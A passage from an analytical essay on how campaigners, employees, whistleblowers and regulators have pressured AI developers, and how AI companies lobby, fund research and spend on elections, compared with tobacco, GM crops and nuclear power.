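OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which later controlled the company that sells ChatGPT. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end that control so that the company could raise money more easily. Community groups, former employees and AI researchers asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, because the law requires a charity to use its assets for its purpose. In May 2025 OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control.

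Under the final terms, which the two attorneys general accepted that October, the nonprofit holds about a quarter of the shares and appoints the company's directors. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to hold back a model. But OpenAI also removed the limit on how much its investors could earn, so opponents did not get everything they wanted. Like pipeline opponents, they had an advantage because OpenAI could not easily go ahead while either attorney general objected.

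Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sought more in court. Fortune (2026) reports that he wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and OpenAI's for-profit structure undone. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the court dismissed his claims.

### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first US state law specifically to protect whistleblowers at AI developers. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel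 and give the person who reported a problem monthly updates on what they have done about it.

The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. It does not protect reports to a newspaper or an outside research group, and it does not cover contractors or most ordinary engineers. A similar law for tobacco would not have covered Merrell Williams, the paralegal at an outside law firm who leaked Brown & Williamson's papers.

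European law goes further. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It also protects contractors, and lets people go public if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. But most employees of the leading developers work in the United States, where Senator Chuck Grassley proposed nationwide protection for AI workers in May 2025.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

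On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later the researchers denied the allegation in an open letter, which they addressed to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

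ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns, but gave no details. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

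Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages. A company can have a fair rule about confidential material and still enforce it most strictly against people it finds inconvenient. METR had already published a detailed report on the break-in in August, so the dismissals did not suppress those findings. The researchers worried mainly about the next case, because they thought their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. OpenAI defended the dismissals in its reply.

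SB 53 may not help the three much, since it doesn't protect disclosures to METR. The law could help if they had also raised a serious danger with a manager and could show that this contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

### Petitions and walkouts by employees

AI researchers are hard to replace, which gives them leverage that outside campaigners lack. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. It also abandoned Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, after the press revealed it and employees protested. But the Pentagon found other contractors for Maven, and in February 2025 Google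 dropped its promise about weapons.

*$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) counts 153 actions by Google and Microsoft workers reported in American newspapers. Anonymous leaks and quiet internal protests, such as petitions, each made up 22 percent. Only 14 percent concerned war or Palestine, while 28 percent concerned matters such as pay and employment status. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s, though Abdalla acknowledges that newspapers may have lost interest since then. The paper argues that such actions have also become less effective because companies punish activists more and sign contracts that they can't cancel under pressure from staff.

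His search ended in March 2025, and at least one later action fits his account badly. That September, Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit from some of its cloud and AI services after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was using them to store Palestinians' phone calls. Employees had been protesting for more than a year against Microsoft's work for the Israeli military, and the company had dismissed several of them.

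Employees do not always want to restrain their employer. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just dismissed. He returned within days. Many employees expected to sell shares soon at a high price, and Anthropic's employees now own shares in a public company. Workers who label data for AI systems have no such stake, but they are much easier to replace. Computer Weekly (2026) reports that 339 data labellers in Kenya formed an association in February 2025 to seek better pay and recognition.

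### Protests and a boycott

PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in May 2023, wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI development and tells its members to obey the law. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate PauseAI US, says she expelled two activists who wanted to break the law in protest (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). The two founded Stop AI in 2024. In February 2025, Stop AI members chained the front door of an OpenAI office and sat in front of it, and OpenAI called the police. A jury convicted one of them, a 68-year-old woman, of trespassing and interfering with business (SF District Attorney, *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*).

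In April 2026 a man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public forum. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Goldman quotes one researcher who blames talk of extinction for radicalising anxious young people, and another who warns against confusing such groups with violent ones. In Feinberg and colleagues' experiments, extreme protests reduced support for a movement, so the attack may have hurt even the campaigners who condemned it.

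Some protesters have asked for less than an immediate halt. In September 2025, hunger strikers outside Google DeepMind's London office wanted the company to promise to stop if every other major developer did. Stop the AI Race, which marched in San Francisco in March 2026, made a similar demand. The writer Robin Sloan notices the same idea in a post by the Anthropic Institute, which said it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development. The protesters may have influenced Anthropic's position, but many of its staff already held such views. Such a promise would also require nothing of Anthropic until its competitors agreed.

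Even the largest demonstrations were small. Irreplaceable, a group that climate, civil rights and union leaders launched in August 2026, held rallies in 50 American cities on 20 October to demand a freeze on AI development until Congress sets rules. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco.

A boycott got a quicker response. In early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, at first because OpenAI's president had given $25 million to a group supporting Trump. It grew at the end of February, when OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon just after Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The organisers soon claimed more than 1.5 million participants, including people who had only shared a post. Even if all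 of them had left, OpenAI would have lost less than 0.2 percent of its roughly 900 million weekly users. But users could switch to a rival chatbot in minutes, much as shoppers in 1975 could buy a roll-on deodorant instead of a spray can. Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against the surveillance of Americans. That change can't be attributed to the boycott alone, because hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google had signed a letter on the same issue.

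### The statement against Anthropic

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a warning about the risk of extinction from AI, which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the center released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "yet races to build it first". The statement calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

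*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers also criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitments to pause and for lobbying to weaken safety bills. The signatories included Nobel laureates, the leaders of PauseAI and people who want AI built as fast as possible. The group's breadth makes it hard to dismiss as a faction, but some signatories have interests of their own. Several run AI companies, and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised Musk's xAI.

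The statement revealed no secrets and contained no specific request to Anthropic. The share sale went ahead and raised a record sum of more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and closer to $1 trillion nine days later. Investors had been selling AI shares since before the offering, so the drop is not evidence that the statement worked. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company still aimed to make its rivals compete on safety.

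On the day of Anthropic's IPO, more than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. They heard from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the company in September over safety. Pho (2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*) saw police handcuff at least four people for blocking the doors. By 2 December, Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike there (Pho, 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*).

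### Which campaigns produced a constraint

| Action | Demand | Company's response | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vox's reporting, 2024 | Explain the exit agreements | OpenAI released most former staff from them | Disclosure, indirectly |
| Restructuring campaign, 2025 | Keep the nonprofit in control | OpenAI changed its plan | Rule |
| Maven letter, 2018 | End the Pentagon contract | Google let it expire | Reduced output, later reversed |
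| QuitGPT, 2026 | Leave ChatGPT | OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract | Rule, in a contract |
| PauseAI and Stop AI protests | Halt development | Carried on | None |
| Researchers' letter, October 2026 | Protect outside monitoring | OpenAI defended the dismissals | None so far |
| Statement on Anthropic, November 2026 | Reject Anthropic's bid for power | Anthropic sold its shares | None so far |

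The successful campaigns asked for something a company could grant while continuing its main business. They also had help from someone the company needed, such as an attorney general, its own researchers or customers with an alternative. Protest outside one AI developer's office is unlikely to make it halt development, because a developer that halted alone would lose ground to its competitors. Protesters might still make voters care more about AI and so help pass a law that binds every developer. At the end of the year, there was little evidence either way.

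### Who reports on the developers

Many of these campaigns relied on reporters, who are now fewer in number. Rebuild Local News and Muck Rack estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 8 local journalists for every 100,000 people, down from about 40 in 2002. The national press still covers the developers' headquarters. The shortage matters more in the rural counties where companies build data centres, since workplaces broke more rules after a local paper closed.

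Some news companies also do business with the developers. OpenAI pays several for the use of their articles, including the Associated Press and News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*. Vox's owner signed such a deal a week after Vox published the documents about exit agreements. The *New York Times* has the opposite conflict of interest, because it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

So far the payments have not stopped damaging stories. The *Journal* was first to report the October dismissals, and the Associated Press covered both sides of the dispute. But readers cannot see which stories an editor decides not to pursue, and the local press near Parkersburg was slow to criticise DuPont, one of its advertisers.

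## How companies resist: evidence from lobbying, election spending and research funding

Campaigners who want a law on AI face companies trying to stop or rewrite it. Public health researchers call such methods the industry playbook, which they trace to tobacco companies and believe other industries have copied. In a 2014 review, Emily Savell and colleagues sorted the tactics that tobacco companies had used against marketing rules into six groups. AI companies have used tactics from all six groups, and their opponents have used tactics from most of them.

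| Tactic | AI companies | Their opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Information: lobbying, paying for research | Grants to computer scientists | Comments and briefings for regulators |
| Building support: allies, advertising, front groups | Meta's advertisements presenting data centres as good for farm towns | Irreplaceable's alliance of climate, civil rights and union leaders |
| Offering a substitute policy | Voluntary safety commitments | Moratoria in place of case-by-case permits |
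| Legal action | Suits against townships that refuse data centres | Suits by families, nonprofits and states |
| Dividing or discrediting the other side | Advertisements against a New York legislator | The statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" |
| Financial incentives | Election spending, payments to towns | Little except election spending |

### Do only harmful industries use the playbook?

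The overlap supports an objection from Snowdon (2025) in *The Corporate Playbook*, a paper for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank that has taken money from tobacco companies. Snowdon points out that a review of the field listed 35 papers on the political tactics of "unhealthy" industries, and none compared those tactics with those of a harmless industry. Researchers who looked at makers of medicines and baby formula found much the same tactics.

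Snowdon also argues that campaigners do what they accuse companies of doing. Staff of Action on Smoking and Health, which campaigned for England's 2007 smoking ban, later said they had won by building a coalition, producing research within months to answer a government proposal, trying to split the pub trade from the tobacco companies, and warning employers that their staff might sue. By his count, that covers five of the six groups of tactics. He adds that if companies always use the same tactics, the tactics can't explain why companies win some fights and lose others.

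Snowdon is largely right about the lists of tactics. Finding that AI companies lobby and form alliances doesn't show whether they resemble cigarette makers. But he accepts that the tobacco companies' campaign of doubt was distinctive. Its worst feature was that the companies publicly denied what their own scientists had told them, which a list of tactics doesn't capture. A better test would compare AI companies' public statements with their private records, most of which no outsider has seen.

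His last point is a good reason to compare places where a company used a tactic with places where it did not. Researchers have made some of these comparisons for tobacco preemption, but hardly any for AI.

### Counting tactics in news reports

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, tried to measure how often such tactics appear in news about AI. They listed 27 "mechanisms of capture" in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, pressure through the market, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

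The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from their collection of articles on regulation and industry's influence on it. For the other 75, they searched the periods around the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France between 2023 and 2025, which returned 24,629 results. They kept only the Reuters stories, selected 181 of those by title, and sampled 75 from them.

Two people coded each article separately and then settled their differences. They recorded 249 instances of the mechanisms, and all but 11 articles contained at least one. Attempts to shape public debate were the most common category, followed by evasion of the law, such as ignoring privacy or copyright rules or interpreting them in a self-serving way. About half of the articles contained an argument against regulation. The most common arguments were that it stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it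 creates red tape (15).

These counts depend heavily on who coded the articles and which articles they read. Before they discussed their coding, the two coders had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and entirely different ones for 35. The selection of articles mattered even more, because lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the researchers' own collection but in 3 percent of the Reuters sample. Lobbying mostly happens in private, so a count of news stories includes only the lobbying that reporters found out about.

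The definitions are also very broad. An official who repeats an industry argument counts as evidence of capture, even if the argument persuaded him on its merits. A company that breaks copyright law counts too, although it has not influenced anyone who writes the law. Without another industry for comparison, nobody can say whether 249 is a lot. The paper is therefore more useful as a checklist for investigators than as a measurement. Birhane and colleagues state that their results do not show how the tactics affected regulation.

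### Who pays for AI research

Tobacco companies paid for thousands of scientific papers, and their lawyers often chose which projects to fund. They turned down proposals that treated smoking as dangerous and supported work on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) asked whether large technology companies had gained a similar position in AI research. They searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants and awards from 14 companies.

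| Professors | With known funding | Funded by a technology company | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 149 | 77 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 83 | 48 | 58% |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 33 | 19 | 58% |

Counting past jobs and student fellowships raises the share to 84 percent of all the professors and to 32 of the 33 who had written on ethics. These percentages exclude everyone whose funding the researchers could not determine, 118 people in the first row. If none of those 118 had taken company money, the 52 percent would fall to 29 percent. Professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have company money than other AI researchers, so there is no sign in the table that companies singled out their potential critics.

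Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money from technology companies would influence researchers whatever the companies intended, because people who need grants learn which questions get funded. They do not claim that the companies set out to distort research. They note that the tobacco industry's intentions became known only through lawsuits, and that technology, unlike tobacco, has done a lot of good.

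A count of grants can't prove this, though it is plausible. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero found stronger evidence for tobacco in 1998, when they compared 106 review articles on second-hand smoke. Of the reviews by authors with industry ties, 94 percent concluded that second-hand smoke was harmless, compared with 13 percent of the others. A similar comparison of industry-funded and independent papers on AI's risks would be much more informative than another count of grants.

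AI companies now do much of the research on AI themselves. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta all ranked among the top 20 organisations by number of papers accepted in 2023 at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. Tobacco companies never had comparable standing in cancer research. Outsiders who want to study the most capable models usually depend on the developers for access.

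### Asking for more evidence

Casper and colleagues mainly discuss calls to delay AI rules until there is better evidence. They set three statements side by side without naming the speakers, and the statements are hard to tell apart. One came from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Casper and colleagues also report that 5 of the 17 people who wrote a prominent call for "evidence-based" AI policy had company positions that the article did not list.

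People who call for more research on AI risk may sound like the tobacco companies without sharing their motive. Tobacco companies asked for more research when their own scientists already accepted that smoking causes cancer, whereas many people who say the evidence on AI catastrophes is thin sincerely think so. Waiting for more evidence can also be right, because early findings may not hold up, as happened with the chromosome study at Love Canal.

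Casper and colleagues partly accept this. They separate rules on what a developer may do with its models from rules on how it operates, such as requirements to register large models, report incidents and let outsiders assess risks. Thin evidence can justify postponing the first kind of rule, but it is a reason to adopt the second kind sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Companies may object that the information they disclose would lead to tougher laws and lawsuits. Casper and colleagues reply that legislators would be acting on what they had learned, which is what evidence-based policy means. The reply is sound, but it also explains why a company might fight a rule that only requires it to disclose information.

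In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) counted the sources cited in 2,664 detailed public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Comments of the same length from civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many, and those from universities 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

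This is the kind of comparison that Snowdon finds missing, and the results do not fit the playbook well. Businesses supplied less technical material than almost everyone else, whereas one theory of capture holds that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that only they can interpret. Businesses were also no more likely than other groups to cite their own work. Tran and colleagues see a conflict between how little these comments supplied and the industry's demands for evidence. However, many businesses in the sample don't develop AI, and the ones that commented may not be the ones that made the demands. A large company can also make its case in a private meeting, which a count of citations would miss.

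### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying the US government in 2025, a record for the company. OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each, which for Anthropic was roughly four times its 2024 total. The companies must report their spending every quarter, so full figures for 2026 will not be available until January 2027. The reports don't separate spending on AI lobbying from spending on other subjects, such as taxes or competition law.

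Companies also have influence because legislators ask them for advice. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She found that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Witnesses with industry backgrounds did not all share the industry's view, though. Several at the last hearing, which was for insiders' perspectives, were former employees who wanted stricter rules.

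Technology companies and their associations spend about 151 million euros a year on lobbying in Brussels, a third more than in 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 large European companies asked the EU to pause important parts of its AI Act for two years. That November the European Commission proposed to delay the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. The rules had been due to apply from August 2026, but under the proposal they could start as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to the later dates.

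The companies got much of what they had asked for, but that does not prove their lobbying caused it. The technical standards companies would need in order to comply were badly behind schedule, several governments feared that Europe was falling behind economically, and the Trump administration was pressing the EU to loosen its technology laws. Any of these might have caused a delay. The delay does not affect the duties on developers of general models such as GPT or Claude, which began to apply in August 2025. It mainly benefits companies that build or use AI for hiring, lending and similar decisions.

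### Election money in 2026

American companies and rich individuals can give unlimited sums to a super PAC, a committee that campaigns for or against candidates without coordinating with them. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with around $100 million and supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors.

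Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave the group $1 million. Anthropic has also given millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the money is not spent on elections. Cigarette makers rarely divided like this. A split in an industry helps its opponents, but here it also means that one developer's preferences shape the demands of the campaign for regulation.

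Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies, which had spent heavily in 2024 to punish unfriendly candidates. Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. It spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. In June Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry network defeated its chosen opponent but did not gain an ally.

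Both networks spent far less after the primaries. Sledge calculated shortly before the November election that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Among those races, committees linked to Leading the Future spent the most on South Carolina's Senate race, with $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. Annie Andrews, the Democrat, who called Graham "Data Center Darline", won the race.

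Win rates are a poor guide to what election spending achieved. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, written the day after the election, White (2026) found that the side backed by crypto or AI committees had lost nine of the 12 competitive races with a result. Most of the money in that count came from crypto, including $64 million spent on the Ohio Senate race.

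Losses are also hard to interpret. Most Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races lost, but Democrats won control of Congress that year, so many of those Republicans would have lost anyway. A committee can also have influence without winning races. Legislators considering an AI bill know what happened to Bores, and election results don't show the bills they may decide not to write. Still, the threat looks weaker than it did in June. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

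### The fight over state laws

The companies have repeatedly sought the national rulebook that Leading the Future wants. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. Child safety groups and state attorneys general of both parties objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That autumn its supporters tried and failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

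President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so each law stands unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. Birhane and colleagues therefore overstate the order's effect when they describe it as banning state regulation. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later in December.

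In March 2026 the White House sent Congress an outline for a law that would override state rules on AI development but leave states their zoning powers over data centres. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, published a draft that would partly override state rules and impose new duties on developers. Congress was still divided in October, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating there. It would have set national safety rules and overridden some state laws. Safety advocates attacked it as too weak, and Anthropic conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

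Depending on its wording, the clause might cancel only state rules on testing the most capable models, or it might also block the consumer protection suits that eight states filed against OpenAI that month. The federal law on cigarette labels, for example, blocked some of smokers' claims but not their fraud claims.

Developers have good reason to want a single law, because they can't easily train a different model for each state. A strict rule in one large state may therefore change what they sell everywhere. Suppose each of the 50 states had a 5 percent chance of passing such a rule, independently of the others. Then

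chance that at least one state passes it = 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Opponents have an advantage at the state level because they need to win in only one state, while the companies have to win in all 50. This holds even though states copy one another, so the outcomes are not really independent. Federal preemption reverses this advantage, because the companies then need only one victory in Congress to stop opponents from pursuing their case in the states.

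The same reasoning applies to data centres, whose opponents are strongest in towns and counties. Most federal proposals so far concern AI models and would leave local moratoria in place. A law that removed local control over data centre sites would hurt the opposition more than losing many council votes. It would also be harder to pass, because members of Congress who voted for it would have to defend it in places that had just voted against data centres.

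A national law that preempts state laws could still benefit the public if it set strict testing rules. It would protect people in states that would never have passed such rules, and it could reach every developer in the country. How much opponents get in exchange for preemption depends on how much the companies fear state action. Tobacco companies often conceded only weak statewide smoking laws in return for preemption. Opponents of AI companies have more bargaining power while state laws and lawsuits are still multiplying, and they would lose most of it when a federal override took effect.

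## Studies that compare AI with earlier industries

The conclusion drawn from comparing AI with an earlier industry can depend on which industry is chosen. Axios' *Data center backlash echoes fossil fuel politics* (2026) compares data centres with pipelines and fracking, and notes that the singer Willie Nelson has protested against all three. ZNetwork's *The Data Center Rebellion* suggests a comparison with the movement against toxic dumps that grew up after Love Canal. *What history can teach us about data center resistance*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, uses the American railways, whose promoters also thought progress was inevitable. Towns in New York helped to stop fracking there, but the railways reached the Pacific, so the fracking comparison gives opponents of data centres more reason for hope than the railway comparison does.

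### Harrison's six technologies

In 2023, Charlie Harrison, a researcher who has taken part in protests against AI, tried to choose technologies to compare with AI systematically. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had compared AI with general-purpose technologies such as the printing press and concluded that it would spread whatever anyone did. Harrison objected that individual inventors had developed most of those technologies, whereas a few rich companies develop AI and governments compete over it. He looked for technologies that large companies or rival states had promoted, that people had wanted to stop for reasons similar to those for stopping AI (usually fear of a catastrophe), and that had faced a protest movement that might have made a difference.

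He settled on nuclear weapons, nuclear power, fossil fuels, CFCs, genetically modified (GM) crops, and experiments in cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. For each he estimated

effect of protest = chance of the outcome with protests − chance of it without them

| Outcome | Harrison's estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Britain adopts stricter climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Harvard cancels a sunlight-reflection test in Sweden, 2021 | 30–60 |
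| Europe stops approving GM crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| President Reagan turns towards arms control, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Germany phases out nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| The US bans CFC spray cans, 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan gives up its nuclear weapons, 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden drops its nuclear weapons programme, 1960s | 1–15 |

Harrison warns that he spent only two to four hours on each case. The ranges are his judgement, and no data support the difference between, say, 30 and 50. He also kept only cases where protest might have worked, which favoured success, so the list can't show how often protest stops a technology. It is better evidence against Suleyman's view that nobody could hold such technologies back, because a few solid counterexamples are enough to refute that view.

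In one of the clearest cases, the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in northern Europe, and Swedish environmental groups asked Harvard in February 2021 to call off a balloon flight that would only have tested equipment. Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold about a month later, and it never took place. But a university with a small research budget is much easier to stop than a company that has invested billions. In Kazakhstan, protesters forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989, but American money and diplomacy probably did more than the protests to persuade the country to give up its nuclear weapons after independence.

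### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Harrison's second study is much more thorough. He spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of European protests against GM crops and questioned six historians.

Campaigners had criticised GM crops since the 1980s without attracting much attention. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, and the first GM crops reached Europe that year. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Both the disease and the cloning made people uneasy about what scientists and farmers were doing to food and animals, though neither had anything to do with GM crops. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain.

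Several countries banned GM crops that the European Union had approved. The British supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and its main competitors followed within about a year. In June 1999 five governments said they would block new approvals, and the EU approved no more GM crops until 2004. Activists also destroyed trial fields, which made research more expensive, and the number of trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

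Harrison credits several conditions for this success. AI's opponents now have some of them:

| Condition | Europe, late 1990s | AI in the US, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An uneasy public | Yes | Yes |
| Shocking events | Mad cow disease, Dolly | The Hugging Face break-in, with less effect so far |
| Allies in power | Green parties in several governments | Many on data centres and child safety, few on halting development |
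| Several places to block it | A few countries could stop EU approvals | Yes for data centres, less so for models |
| Large buyers who could refuse | Supermarkets | Few |
| Little benefit to consumers | Yes | No |

In 2023 Harrison thought the lack of political allies was the main obstacle for AI's opponents, and that has partly changed. He was also encouraged that the biotechnology industry had lost in Europe despite spending more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. He judged that AI companies were spending less than that industry had, but this is no longer true. Meta alone spent more on lobbying in 2025 than the whole biotechnology industry did in an average year of that period.

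The same companies sold the same kinds of seed in America, where farmers now plant more than 70 million hectares of GM crops, compared with about 0.1 million in the EU. This contrast is good evidence that politics decided the outcome, not the technology. But it can't show which condition mattered most, because Europe and America differed in nearly all of them.

Opponents of GM crops won in Europe although nobody had shown that the approved crops made anyone ill. The Argument's *When environmentalists choose panic over progress* blames similar campaigns for decades of delay to Golden Rice, a GM variety meant to prevent the vitamin A deficiency that blinds and kills children. Technical problems caused some of the delay, since the first version contained too little of the nutrient to help much. But a campaign's success in stopping any technology, including AI, is no evidence that the technology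 deserved to be stopped.

### What opposition did to nuclear power

The same objection applies to nuclear power on a larger scale. A power company finished the Shoreham reactor on Long Island in the 1980s at a cost of more than $5 billion. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, federal regulators required an evacuation plan for every plant. Suffolk County decided that people could not evacuate Long Island safely and refused to take part in a plan. The state supported the county. In 1989 the company agreed to close the plant, which had never sold power commercially, and electricity customers paid most of the cost.

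In Germany, the Green party grew out of the anti-nuclear movement and joined a government that agreed in 2000 to phase out the country's nuclear reactors. In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel extended the reactors' operating lives, which was expected to earn their owners about 73 billion euros in extra profit. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, huge protests followed and the Greens won a state that Merkel's party had governed for almost sixty years. She reversed her decision within months, and the last reactors closed in April 2023.

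*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues that opposition to nuclear power kept it expensive, because engineers had fewer plants to build and so fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. It also points out that regulators take the blame for an approval that goes wrong but get little credit for one that goes well. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that countries resisting nuclear power lose 1 billion to 10 billion dollars and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, mainly because of air pollution from coal. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimate that Germany's nuclear phase-out alone costs 3 billion to 8 billion euros a year.

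Opposition was only one cause of nuclear power's setbacks. American power companies were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, as borrowing became expensive and growth in electricity demand slowed. Construction costs also rose in France, where opponents had much less influence.

Scholars who apply nuclear history to AI have mostly ignored these campaigns. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and sorted them into four subjects: early attempts to control a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and safety regulation. Public opposition is not among them. She argues that the comparison is useful even where AI differs from nuclear technology, because it provides concepts and warnings about failed policies, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. However, she included only works that used nuclear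 history to make recommendations about AI, so her review was unlikely to find the comparison useless.

### The California report and the law that followed

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how California should regulate the most capable models. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), examines the histories of tobacco, energy and the internet for moments when a different rule might have changed what followed.

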